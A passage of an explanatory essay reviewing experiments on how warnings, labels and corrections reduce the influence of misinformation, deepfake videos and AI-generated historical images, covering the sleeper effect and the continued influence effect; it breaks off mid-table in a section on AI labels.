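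Participants watched the crime without sound and only heard the misleading account, so the scans gave a clue to which one they were remembering. During the final test, warned participants showed more activity in visual areas of the brain and less in auditory areas than unwarned participants, regardless of when the warning came. People with more visual activity were also less likely to be misled. A warning apparently helps people retrieve what they saw instead of what they heard about it.

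A follow-up, *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, examined brain activity while people listened to the misleading account. Advance warnings lowered activity in auditory areas and raised it in visual areas, even though there was nothing to look at. People with more of this visual activity were later more accurate about the details the account had misstated. The researchers suggest that warned listeners were replaying the video in their minds and checking the account against it, though they call this speculative.

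If they are right, an advance warning helps most when people can remember an original. Someone who knows the genuine photograph of the man in front of the tanks can compare it with an altered copy. A viewer who sees a picture of an invented Auschwitz prisoner has no original to remember, so the warning can only make them doubt the picture.

### Warnings just before the test

Blank and Launay pooled 25 papers in which researchers warned people after the misleading account, immediately before the memory test. The table gives average results from the experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups.

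| Result | No warning | Warning before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory, misled people or items | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct memory, control | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| **Loss of accurate memory (points)** | **23.2** | **8.1** |
| False detail accepted, misled people or items | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| False detail accepted, control | 17.7% | 19.5% |
| **Extra false details accepted (points)** | **24.6** | **9.1** |

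By these figures, warnings removed 65% of the loss of accurate memory and 63% of the extra acceptance of false details. Blank and Launay's other headline figure, that warnings cut the effect to 43% of its size, understates how well the warnings worked. They divided one odds ratio by another (1.47 by 3.40), but an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect. Even a perfect warning would therefore seem to leave 29% of the effect (1 divided by 3.40).

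The 65% figure slightly overstates the benefit of warnings, because warned people also scored 3.3 points lower than unwarned people on the control details. That drop was not statistically significant, but perhaps the warning made them doubt things they had really seen. Compared with the unwarned control figure, warnings recovered only 11.8 of the 23.2 lost points, or 51%.

Blank and Launay also asked how specific a warning has to be. A specific warning identifies a particular item as false, while a generic one only alerts people that false items exist or may exist. They sorted the warnings into four levels:

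- The account may contain errors.
- The account does contain errors.
- No correct answer on the test appears in the account.
- A particular detail is wrong.

Surprisingly, more specific warnings did not work significantly better, but the comparison is weak because only two papers used warnings that identified the false detail, and their results conflict. In a 1993 experiment, Wright told participants that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal with her breakfast, and the false detail's effect almost vanished. Eakin and colleagues reported in 2003 that a moderate effect remained after similar warnings. They think the false detail kept blocking access to the real one even after people knew it was false.

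The only warnings that clearly worked better than the others explained the purpose of the experiment and why it contained false information, much as a debriefing does. No significant misinformation effect remained in the three papers that used them.

Newer experiments also support generic warnings. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, participants were warned only that other people's reports could contain details inconsistent with the event, and were advised to rely on their own memory. The warning reduced acceptance of false details in a recognition test. Spearing, Mah and colleagues point out in *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* that police interviewers could not give most earlier warnings, because they do not know which source is wrong. The general instructions they designed for that situation can also reduce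 the misinformation effect.

Generic warnings appear more effective in these results than in the Slate experiment, where many readers still could not pick out the invented event after a general alert. This may be because laboratory witnesses have a real memory to fall back on, while a reader who has accepted that Obama shook hands with Ahmadinejad has no competing memory of the two men not meeting.

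Studies of warnings given just before the test also don't address whether people forget the warning. Seventeen of the 25 papers included a test within 15 minutes of the misleading account, and only one had a delay as long as five weeks. The length of this delay made no clear difference, but participants always got the warning right before the questions. The research therefore shows that a fresh warning can help even when the memory is old, but it provides little evidence on whether a warning still helps long after people see it.

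### Labels on repeated claims

People often see a popular fake more than once, and repeated statements tend to seem truer than new ones, a pattern called the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations.

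Information that a statement was false, given when people first met it, changed the result a lot. Without any such cue, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 standard deviations. With one, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones (−0.18). But the type of cue mattered. Ye and colleagues compared each type with no cue at all:

| Cue that a statement was false | Change in the effect of repetition | Number of results |
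|---|---|---|
| Feedback after a delay | −1.12 | 7 |
| Immediate feedback | −0.91 | 2 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Qualifying phrase, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Label | +0.04 | 5 |

Labels, the cue most like a disclosure caption, made no detectable difference. The estimate rests on only five results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.29 to +0.38, so labels might still cancel up to about two-thirds of the effect of repetition. Wording could explain some of the uncertainty. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling a statement "disputed" by fact-checkers had little effect, while labeling it "false" eliminated the effect of repetition. "AI-generated" is less explicit than either about whether the event happened.

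General warnings that some statements might be false did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition, whether people were warned before first seeing the statements or before the test. This contrasts with the witness experiments. People usually have no memory of their own to check trivia statements and headlines against, and in that respect these are more like historical fakes.

*The Trajectory of Truth* considered whether repetition would matter more over time, because people remember a claim but forget where they read it, or less, because the feeling of familiarity fades. It tested people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they had first seen the statements. The effect of repetition was present every time but shrank as the delay grew, so for claims without a label, the loss of familiarity outweighed any effect of forgetting the source. Claims that people had good reason to distrust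 at first are a different case.

### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and two colleagues measured the opinions of American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between these soldiers and others who had not seen the film was larger nine weeks after the screening than five days after. Persuasion usually fades, but here it had grown, and the researchers called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. They suspected the soldiers had remembered the film's message but forgotten that it came from a source they distrusted.

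Researchers now use the term "sleeper effect" for a delayed increase in a message's influence. People receive a persuasive message with a discounting cue, meaning a reason to disbelieve it, such as a disclaimer, an untrustworthy source or, for a picture, a disclosure caption. The cue limits the message's influence at first, but that influence grows later as the cue's effect fades.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, describe three explanations for this effect. People may forget the cue that discredited a message. They may remember the cue but stop connecting it with the message. Or the influence of both may fade, with the cue's fading faster. Hovland's team dropped the forgetting explanation when they found that people could still name the untrustworthy source weeks later. By analogy, a Facebook user might remember that many Holocaust pictures on the site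 carried AI labels and still fail to connect a label with the picture of Hannelore Kaufmann.

On average, the sleeper effect is small. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the experiments and found that persuasion rose over time by about 0.08 standard deviations among people who had received a discounting cue, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The two measurements were typically a little over two weeks apart. Some researchers had earlier concluded that the effect was too unreliable to be worth studying.

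The effect depends on conditions that the average doesn't show. The message has to be persuasive on its own, and the cue has to be strong enough to suppress it at first. The increase was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the cue came after it. In 17 experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, the effect appeared mostly when people learned the reason for distrust after the message.

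A caption beneath a picture may well meet the condition about order, since people see the image before they read the text. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers one possible reason that order matters. On this account, people who know from the start that a source is unreliable build the doubt into their mental model of what happened. People who find out later store the doubt as a separate memory, and its link to the model soon weakens. The researchers judged 45 minutes long enough for the link to weaken.

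A 1978 experiment by Gruder and colleagues shows that the strength of the cue matters. Participants read a message and then one of five cues. Some cues were disclaimers saying that the message's conclusion was wrong, and others were meant to provoke resistance to persuasion. The table gives Kumkale and Albarracín's figures in standard deviations. The middle column shows how much the message persuaded people at first despite the cue, compared with people who had not read the message.

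| Cue after the message | Persuasion at first | Change by the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer that did not restate the conclusion | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Statement that provoked resistance | 0.34 | +0.17 |
| Disclaimer that restated the conclusion | 0.15 | +0.23 |
| Provoking statement and disclaimer that did not restate it | 0.07 | +0.44 |
| Provoking statement and disclaimer that restated it | −0.02 | +0.39 |

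The cues that worked best at first lost the most. For every cue, the two columns add up to between 0.37 and 0.51, though this sum is crude because each column uses its own scale and every estimate has a wide margin of error. The five cues differed greatly at the first test but hardly at all by the second. An experiment that tests several captions within minutes could therefore favor one whose advantage will not last.

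A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake picture's influence halves every eight weeks, while the chance that a viewer still connects the caption with it starts at 100% and halves every two weeks. The harm that remains is:

harm with caption = picture's influence × (1 − P(link))

| Weeks since viewing | Harm without a caption | P(link) | Harm with a caption |
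|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 42% |
| 4 | 71% | 25% | 53% |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 47% |
| 16 | 25% | 0.4% | 25% |

The captioned picture does no harm on the first day and the most harm at around four weeks. A test on the first day would show the caption removing all the harm, while a test at eight weeks would show it removing 6%. The real rates of fading for captioned pictures are unknown. If the picture's influence faded much faster than the caption's, the harm would stay small throughout.

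Most research on the sleeper effect concerns opinions about written arguments. Underwood and Pezdek (1998), in *Memory suggestibility as an example of the sleeper effect*, looked for it in memory, using the three-stage design. They attributed the misleading account to either a credible or an untrustworthy source and tested people ten minutes or a month later. The untrustworthy source misled people less than the credible one after ten minutes, but not after a month. Of these results, this is the closest to the case of a fake picture of a real event, because people had a reason to doubt the false details when they first encountered them but still later reported them as something they had seen.

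False memories of childhood can also become more common over repeated interviews. Drouin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ira Hyman and colleagues in which none of 20 students recalled an invented childhood event at the first interview, but 20% did at the second. In a second experiment, with 51 students and different events, 0%, 17.6% and 25.4% did so over three interviews. Hyman's team suggested that students had begun to attribute thoughts prompted by the researchers to childhood. Even without interviewers, a false memory prompted by a fake childhood picture might get stronger while the effect of the picture's caption fades.

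### Fake headlines two weeks later

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested warnings in a form much closer to social media. They showed Americans 15 news headlines with photographs, three of which Grady had made up. One of the three favoured Democrats, one favoured Republicans and one was neutral. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Everyone learned that the three stories were false, but at different points. In one group, a notice covered the headline and picture until participants clicked to acknowledge it, much like a warning Facebook had introduced. In another, a red warning box appeared below the story. The last group rated each story before learning it was made up, so their first ratings show how believable it was without a warning. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the same headlines again, with no warnings.

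The advance notice worked well at first. Compared with the group that had not yet had a warning, it lowered ratings by 1.28 points on stories that suited participants' politics and by 0.73 points on stories that did not. It also removed most of the usual tendency to believe politically convenient stories. The box below the story did nearly as well.

Two weeks later, people in all three groups rated the false stories as moderately accurate, and they again favoured the ones that suited their side. The advance notice kept a small advantage over the box (0.29 points) but was not significantly better than the correction that came after the rating. When participants had to mark each headline true or false at the end, they marked an average of 1.36 of the three false stories as true. Ratings of the true headlines stayed steady, so participants had not become more likely to believe headlines in general.

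Every group in the experiment learned that the stories were false, so we can't tell how much of the protection was lost. The similar ratings two weeks later could mean that all three warnings had stopped working or that all three still helped somewhat. The clearest evidence that the warnings wore off is that people who had rejected the stories on the first day later found them moderately believable.

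Many people also did not remember the headlines themselves. Two weeks later, averaged over the false headlines, 40% of people remembered seeing them in the first survey, 24% were unsure and 36% did not remember. Among those who had received the advance notice, people who were surer they had seen a headline before believed it more. Grady and colleagues suspect that this group mistook familiarity for truth. One participant in five also reported seeing at least one of the false stories outside the survey, which was impossible because the stories were made up. This is a false memory of the source, like recalling a museum visit instead of a Facebook post, and the people who had it showed a larger rise in belief.

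The second survey resembles seeing a fake that circulates without its caption. Someone who saw the image of the Bengali woman with the apology on Instagram may later see the cropped copy on X. These results suggest the earlier disclosure would not reliably stop them from believing it. If they only saw copies with the caption, the warning would be fresh each time, and the first-day results would be a better guide.

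A caption may have one advantage over these warnings, because it gives a reason to discount the picture. Participants had only the researchers' word that Grady's stories were false. But the headline warnings stated outright that the stories were made up, which an AI caption usually does not.

### Do people remember the label?

Grady and colleagues asked whether people remembered the headlines, but not whether they remembered the warnings. So participants may have forgotten that a story was false, or they may have remembered this but still relied on their impression of the headline. A different experiment measured memory for labels directly and had much better results.

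In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people watched videos of President Joe Biden, each labelled as containing either real or deepfake statements. They later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos from memory. The researchers concluded that labels can help combat misinformation, and published a journal version as *Deepfake Label Recall* (2025).

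But the test came in the same session, after only a few questionnaires. The results are consistent with Grady's finding that warnings wore off over two weeks, since her warnings also worked on the first day. The experiment shows that people can take in labels and connect them with the right video, at least when an experimenter shows them every label.

The scores also need adjusting for guessing, because a person who had forgotten every label would still get about half of the two-choice answers right. With that adjustment, people knew the answer for roughly 88% of the deepfakes and 68% of the real videos, or about 78% overall. Some of the gap between deepfakes and real videos could come from a tendency to answer "deepfake" when unsure. The labels also had a drawback, in that participants wrongly remembered about one real video in six as fake. The Auschwitz museum's staff see this problem on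 a larger scale when commenters dismiss genuine photographs.

Republicans and people with a lower opinion of Biden were better at telling the real videos from the fakes. The researchers explain this with a theory of persuasion that says people sometimes think hard about a message and sometimes rely on quick impressions. If the same is true of historical pictures, viewers who like what a fake shows may be less likely to remember its caption.

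Tests of whether people remember an AI label on a picture after days or weeks are hard to find. The closest delayed test used text that people helped to produce. In *The AI Memory Gap*, 184 participants came up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on and had to identify which ideas and sentences had involved AI.

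People were best at naming the source of an idea when no AI had been involved. Compared with that, their odds of being correct were 95% lower when the idea came from AI and they wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when they had the idea and AI helped with the sentence. For example, if someone is right about their unaided ideas 95% of the time, their odds are 19 to 1. Lowering those odds by 95% makes them about 1 to 1, so the person would be right about half the time. Using AI for both steps partly offset the loss.

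The comparison with captions has limits. These participants had used the chatbot themselves, unlike a viewer of a captioned picture, and the sentences were never labelled. They also had to tell their own work from the AI's, which is harder than telling whether a photograph is real. The finding that does carry over is that participants had the most trouble identifying the source of work that mixed human and AI contributions. Among pictures, the equivalent is an altered genuine photograph, like the colourised one of the praying schoolchildren, where a viewer has to remember which part the AI changed.

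Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Someone who has forgotten a caption may therefore not realize it, and so have no reason to look the picture up again.

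## Does material known to be fake still sway judgement?

Warnings often wear off because people forget them, but false information can also keep affecting people's reasoning when they remember and accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Early experiments used written news reports. Newer ones use deepfake videos with explicit warnings, and suggest that a clear warning removes roughly half of a video's influence on viewers' judgement within minutes. Some of the remaining influence comes from viewers who accept that the video is fake.

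### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment uses a series of reports about a warehouse fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 61 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the investigation, including one about a short circuit near a closet. One group read that the closet contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and later read a correction saying it had been empty. A second group read the same claim but no correction. A comparison group read only that a shop across the street sold such things and that the closet was empty.

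Ten minutes later, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers counted the answers that implied carelessly stored paint or gas. Students who saw no correction gave 3.88 such answers on average, those who saw the correction gave 3.40, and the comparison group gave 1.13. The correction therefore removed about 17% of the influence, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Forgetting can't explain much of the remaining influence, since 80% of the corrected group recalled the correction. In a second experiment with 81 students, 95% of those who read a simple correction remembered it, yet they gave almost as many of these answers as students who never saw one (4.14 versus 4.32).

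When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students in the first experiment blamed the paint and gas. The false information mostly affected how they explained other details, such as the toxic fumes. Asking viewers whether a captioned picture is genuine could miss the same kind of influence. A viewer might correctly say that the riot police in a picture are fake and still give a high figure for arrests.

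### Why a retracted cause lingers

One of the two main explanations, the mental-model account, is that people picture an event as a chain of causes and effects. Removing the paint and gas leaves the fire without a cause. People seem to tolerate a contradiction more easily than a gap, so they keep using the old cause even though they know about the correction.

According to the retrieval account, the false detail and its correction both stay in memory and compete to be recalled. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* explains that, on this view, the effect occurs when people retrieve the false detail but not the correction. Some versions add that people must actively suppress the false detail, which takes effort and can fail.

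Johnson and Seifert's comparison group provides some support for the mental-model account. When asked, 80% of these students remembered what the shop across the street sold, but they rarely mentioned paint or gas when explaining the fire. Remembering the materials was not enough to affect their reasoning. This does not rule out the retrieval account, because paint in another building was never a plausible cause and the students therefore had nothing to suppress.

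The two accounts make different predictions about historical pictures. If the mental-model account is right, a captioned fake should have the most lasting influence when it supplies a missing cause or culprit, as an invented photograph of the soldier who fired the first shot of a massacre would. The riot police added to the picture of the Olympic torch relay and the fake Chernobyl footage do not fill such a gap, because the relay makes sense without the police and the reactor exploded whether or not a camera recorded it.

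The retrieval account implies that any vivid fake can be a problem, because people may recall the scene more easily than the caption. The torch relay result fits this account slightly better, because the note did not remove all of the picture's influence, even though removing the police left nothing unexplained. But some participants may not have believed the note, in which case neither account is needed to explain the result.

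### How much influence is left

The average effect that remains after a correction is much smaller than the warehouse experiment suggests. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of false information. The remaining correlation was only 0.05 in size (p = 0.045), or about 0.1 standard deviations if the groups were of equal size. Someone who had read a corrected falsehood would then show more of its influence than someone who had never read it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

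The effect of corrections varied widely around the average. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times before the correction, or when the correction came after a delay. The last two problems apply to a label that Facebook adds after a picture has spread for a week, but not to a caption that is there from the start. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, so the apology from the Instagram user who posted the picture of the Bengali woman may have had more effect than a platform's label would.

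Researchers at the University of Western Australia tested in 2010 whether knowing about the continued influence effect helps people resist it. They gave 125 students a story about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people returning to their nursing home, and a later one retracted this. Before reading, some students received a general warning that the media do not always check facts before releasing them. Others read a detailed explanation of the effect, with examples. The researchers then counted answers that relied on the passengers being old, such as that they were too frail to climb out.

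| What the students read | Average number of answers that relied on the false detail |
|---|---|
| Story without a retraction | 5.06 |
| Story with a retraction | 4.04 |
| General warning, then story with a retraction | 3.36 |
| Explanation of the effect, then story with a retraction | 2.12 |

In a follow-up experiment, students who never read that the passengers were elderly gave no such answers, so zero is a reasonable baseline. Against that baseline, the retraction alone removed about 20% of the influence, and adding the detailed explanation raised this to 58%. Students who read the explanation recalled the other facts in the story as well as everyone else, which suggests that the explanation did not simply make them cautious about everything.

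The follow-up also combined the explanation with a replacement account of who the passengers were, and 17 of 42 students still relied on the false detail at least once. The researchers asked 17 participants whether they had believed the retraction. The ten who believed it gave an average of 1.30 answers based on the false detail, and the seven who had doubts gave 1.29. These groups are far too small to show that belief makes no difference, but accepting the correction did not always stop participants from relying on the false detail.

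### A confession with a deepfake warning

The students in these experiments learned of the error only after taking in the false information. A disclosure caption can appear first, which should give it an advantage. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings shown before a fake video. They made their own videos so that no participant could have already seen them.

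In the first two experiments, Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. They then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which he admitted taking a bribe. To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed an actor and used software to swap his face for another man's. A control group saw the original film with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words.

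Some participants first read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic one, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". Both warnings came with a brief explanation of deepfakes. After the video, participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The midpoint, labelled "impossible to say", is the sensible answer for someone with no usable evidence.

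In the first experiment, the 75 participants who saw the deepfake after a specific warning gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the 100 in the control group. They also thought Carter less suitable for a public position. The video clearly influenced people despite the warning. But like the MIT experiment on AI-edited pictures, this one had no group that saw the fake without a warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped.

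The second experiment, with 275 people in seven groups, included such a group. Some participants also saw the real video, with or without a warning. The table gives the average guilt ratings. The control group's average was −0.29.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as incriminating as the real confession and raised the rating 2.43 points above the control. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or 63%, and the generic warning reduced it by 58%. With only 34 to 40 people in each of these groups, the experiment could not establish whether one warning worked better than the other.

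Both warnings look less effective when judged by participants' explanations. Among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87% thought Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. The figure was 63% after the generic warning and 47% after the specific one, compared with 10% in the control group. By this measure, the specific warning removed about 52% of the harm and the generic one about 32%.

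The generic warning did not make people more likely to say that the deepfake was fake, but it lowered ratings of Carter's guilt, both among people who had seen the deepfake and among those who had seen the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against generic warnings, which may make people cynical about genuine videos. When the researchers deliberately put the specific warning on the real video, viewers became more inclined to think the video was fake. An archive could expect the same reaction if its genuine photographs were mistakenly labelled "AI-generated".

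In the third experiment, in 2024, 223 British participants watched a two-minute video of Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Some saw the real video and others a deepfake, which AI software generated after training on three minutes of film of the actor telling an unrelated story. When asked whether Palmer had been seen eating a burger, people who saw the real video without a warning averaged 2.00, and those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning averaged 1.04.

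This experiment had no control group, so the share of harm the warning removed depends on what people would have answered without hearing the confession. If they would have chosen "impossible to say" (0), and if the unlabelled deepfake was as persuasive as the real video, the warning removed about 48% of the harm.

### Viewers who accepted the warning

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked whether participants thought the video was a deepfake. Between 60% and 82% of those who saw the specific warning before a deepfake said they thought it was one. The next table gives average guilt ratings for warned people who thought the deepfake was fake and for those who did not. The researchers report the averages for people who thought it was fake. The averages for the others are calculated from those for each whole group. The figures for the second experiment combine both types of warning.

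| Experiment | Control | Warned and thought the video fake | Warned but did not think it fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (bribe) | −0.40 | 0.87 | 0.9 |
| Second (bribe) | −0.29 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| Third (burger) | none | 0.67 | 1.6 |

People who thought the video was fake gave lower guilt ratings in the second and third experiments, but not in the first. Even the lower ratings were too high. In the second experiment, they were 0.72 points above the control, about 30% of the effect of an unlabelled deepfake. Across the three experiments, about half of the people who thought the video was fake still relied on its content to conclude that the person was guilty.

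The researchers describe this subset as people who knew that the video was fake, which is probably too strong. They grouped "maybe yes" with "probably yes" and "definitely yes", so the subset seems to include people who were only suspicious. Someone who thinks a video may be fake has a reason to give it some weight. After the specific warning in the second experiment, viewers of the deepfake averaged 1.88 when asked whether it was fake, a little short of "probably yes".

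Among people who had read the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, 42% cited the warning as a reason in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the third, six of 30 mentioned it, while 24 pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw. If people mostly rely on what they can see, they may be less willing to believe a caption as generated pictures improve.

The second experiment also gives a rough value for P(use), the chance that someone who believes a warning applies it. The specific warning removed 63% of the harm, and 82% of those who read it thought the deepfake was fake. Assuming everyone noticed the warning and nobody forgot it, P(use) was about 76%. This estimate applies to a warning shown on its own screen immediately before a short video.

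### Were they judging evidence or following a story?

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. Carter is fictional, so participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot and answered accordingly, even if they knew that the video was a deepfake. Viewers of a crime film likewise do not call the murderer innocent because an actor played him.

The researchers reply that participants' written explanations dealt with the evidence and its credibility, and that none expressed confusion about the fictional set-up. This is weak reassurance, because participants who were following the story and participants misled by the deepfake would both write that Carter admitted taking the money. Asking whether the video was fake does not help much either, since a participant could truthfully answer that it was a deepfake and still think Carter was guilty in the story. That would explain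 why thinking the video was fake made no difference in the first experiment.

But the story explanation cannot account for everything. If everyone had treated the video as plot, the specific warning would have had little effect, but it lowered the average rating by about a point and a half. Many participants evidently understood that a fake confession is poor evidence. Most likely, the experiments show some real continued influence but exaggerate its size, by an amount that nobody can estimate from these data. This could partly explain why the effect that remained after the specific warning in the second experiment (0.60 standard deviations) was so much larger than Walter and Tukachinsky's average.

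The attention check could also have inflated the results. In the first two experiments, the researchers excluded people who could not say where Carter had hidden the money. This would exclude anyone who stopped paying attention after reading that the video was fake, even though a warning is meant to have that effect. In the first experiment, 29 people failed the check. If all of them had been in the warned group and would have answered like the control group, including them would lower the warned group's average from 0.87 to about 0.52, still well above the control group's.

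### Discrediting a witness who never spoke

If a deepfake still influences viewers after a warning, attacking the credibility of the person in the video might remove the remaining influence. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested this in two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants.

Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman on a podcast said she had seen the driver and recognised him as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. A control group saw no video. Half of the viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false", which goes further than an ordinary AI caption. The warning appeared by itself for at least five seconds.

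In both experiments, people who saw the deepfake thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did, even if they had read the warning. In the first experiment, the warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics.

Spearing and colleagues first tried to make the witness less credible by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one, because earlier studies had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. But participants found the Indian-accented version more reliable and less likely to be a deepfake. The researchers suggest that British listeners may have noticed flaws in the synthetic voice more easily in a familiar accent.

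In the second experiment, a voice-over introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Averaged over people with and without a warning, guilt scores were about 0.68 standard deviations lower for the socialite than for the doctor, while the warning lowered them by about 0.50. The two versions also gave the woman different names, which may have contributed to the difference.

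The witness's reputation should not matter to anyone who fully accepts that the video is fake, because she never made the accusation. Yet the warning and the bad reputation together cut the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with the doctor's version without a warning. The warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.27 standard deviations for the witness with fraud convictions, compared with 0.73 for the doctor, probably because the convictions had already removed much of what the warning would otherwise have removed. This is good evidence that the two measures do not strengthen each other, since the experiment was large enough to detect a modest combined effect.

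Spearing and colleagues explain the remaining influence with the mental-model account. The briefing describes a crime and mentions no other suspect, so rejecting the accusation leaves the crime unsolved. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not test it by including a version with another suspect. The same doubt about fiction applies here, since Whittaker and the accident were invented.

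### Politicians after a fact-check

Experiments with real politicians avoid that problem. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues report one such experiment in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026).

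Participants saw either a real political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seem to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Viewers found both deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards, especially if they had supported those politicians. Fact-checks made viewers even less likely to believe the videos but did not improve their opinions of the politicians. A media-literacy warning shown beforehand had almost no effect.

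The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which is the reverse of the sleeper effect. Pelosi may be a favourable case, because Americans constantly see genuine information about her, which can replace the impression a fake leaves. No such information exists about an invented victim of Auschwitz.

The fact-checks may also have failed because of their content. Petrova describes them as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Showing that a claim about the Capitol riot is false does not show that Pelosi never made it. A correction meant to protect a politician's reputation would need to stress that the politician never said those words.

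Fact-checks worked much better in Dan's (2025) *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or cheaper editing. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. Fact-checks may have worked better here because a scandal is a factual accusation that they can directly refute.

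*Did he or didn't he?* notes that studies of written claims about people also disagree on whether retracted claims continue to affect impressions of a person. One possible reason is that a retracted claim continues to have an effect only when it fits with other things people know about the person. In a list of unrelated good and bad deeds, the claim has no other details to connect, whereas a claim about a bribe or a car crash is part of a story. Many historical fakes come with a story too. The post about Hannelore Kaufmann gave her a home city, an age and a place of death, and these details would still fit together after a viewer learned that AI had made the portrait.

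### Judging a person and remembering an event

None of the deepfake experiments measured memory of a historical event. Clark and Lewandowsky, and Spearing and colleagues, asked for a judgement about a person within minutes, and the longer study about Pelosi and Buma tracked attitudes for a week. Someone can believe that Carter took a bribe without having a false memory. A viewer can also disregard the fake Chernobyl footage today but remember it next year as news coverage.

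Viewers' prior knowledge also matters. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had no information about Carter's guilt except the video. People who know the history of Iwo Jima can rely on that knowledge when they see an AI-made video of the flag-raising, so the video should influence them less once it is labelled. When the victim is obscure or invented, viewers know about as little as those participants knew about Carter, so the study is a better guide to how they will respond.

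Researchers could use the same videos to test memory by asking participants some weeks later whether they had heard of a scandal involving John Carter, where they had heard of it and whether it was true. Anyone who said they had seen it on the news would have a false memory of the source, even if the warning had worked well on the first day.

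## Do AI labels change what people believe about images online?

Clark and Lewandowsky told viewers outright that a video was a deepfake. Social media platforms usually use milder labels, such as "AI-generated" or "Made with AI", on pictures that may be harmless, misleading or mostly true. Large survey experiments since 2023 suggest that these labels make people a little less likely to believe misleading AI-generated images. The labels also make people doubt true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and may lead them to trust unlabelled pictures slightly more.

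### Two purposes for a label

Researchers distinguish process-based labels, which tell viewers how a picture was made, from harm-based labels, which warn that it may deceive them. Some pictures need only one of the two. The colourised photograph of English schoolchildren praying in 1944 needs a process-based label, because AI altered the faces but the children really did pray. Full Fact traced the crowd picture to a date before the march it supposedly showed, so that picture needs a harm-based label. "AI-generated" would not describe the problem.

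Platforms mostly rely on process labels, partly because software can check millions of files for traces of AI, while a person has to check whether a claim is false.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and 4,356 that December. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as both AI-generated and misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a small banner under the picture. Participants said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task and then rated their belief in its main claim. The table gives the change in belief, in standard deviations, compared with the unlabelled post. Figures with an asterisk are calculated from the published averages.

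| Wording of the label | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| "AI-generated": made using artificial intelligence | −0.14 |
| "Artificial": edited or digitally altered | −0.20* |
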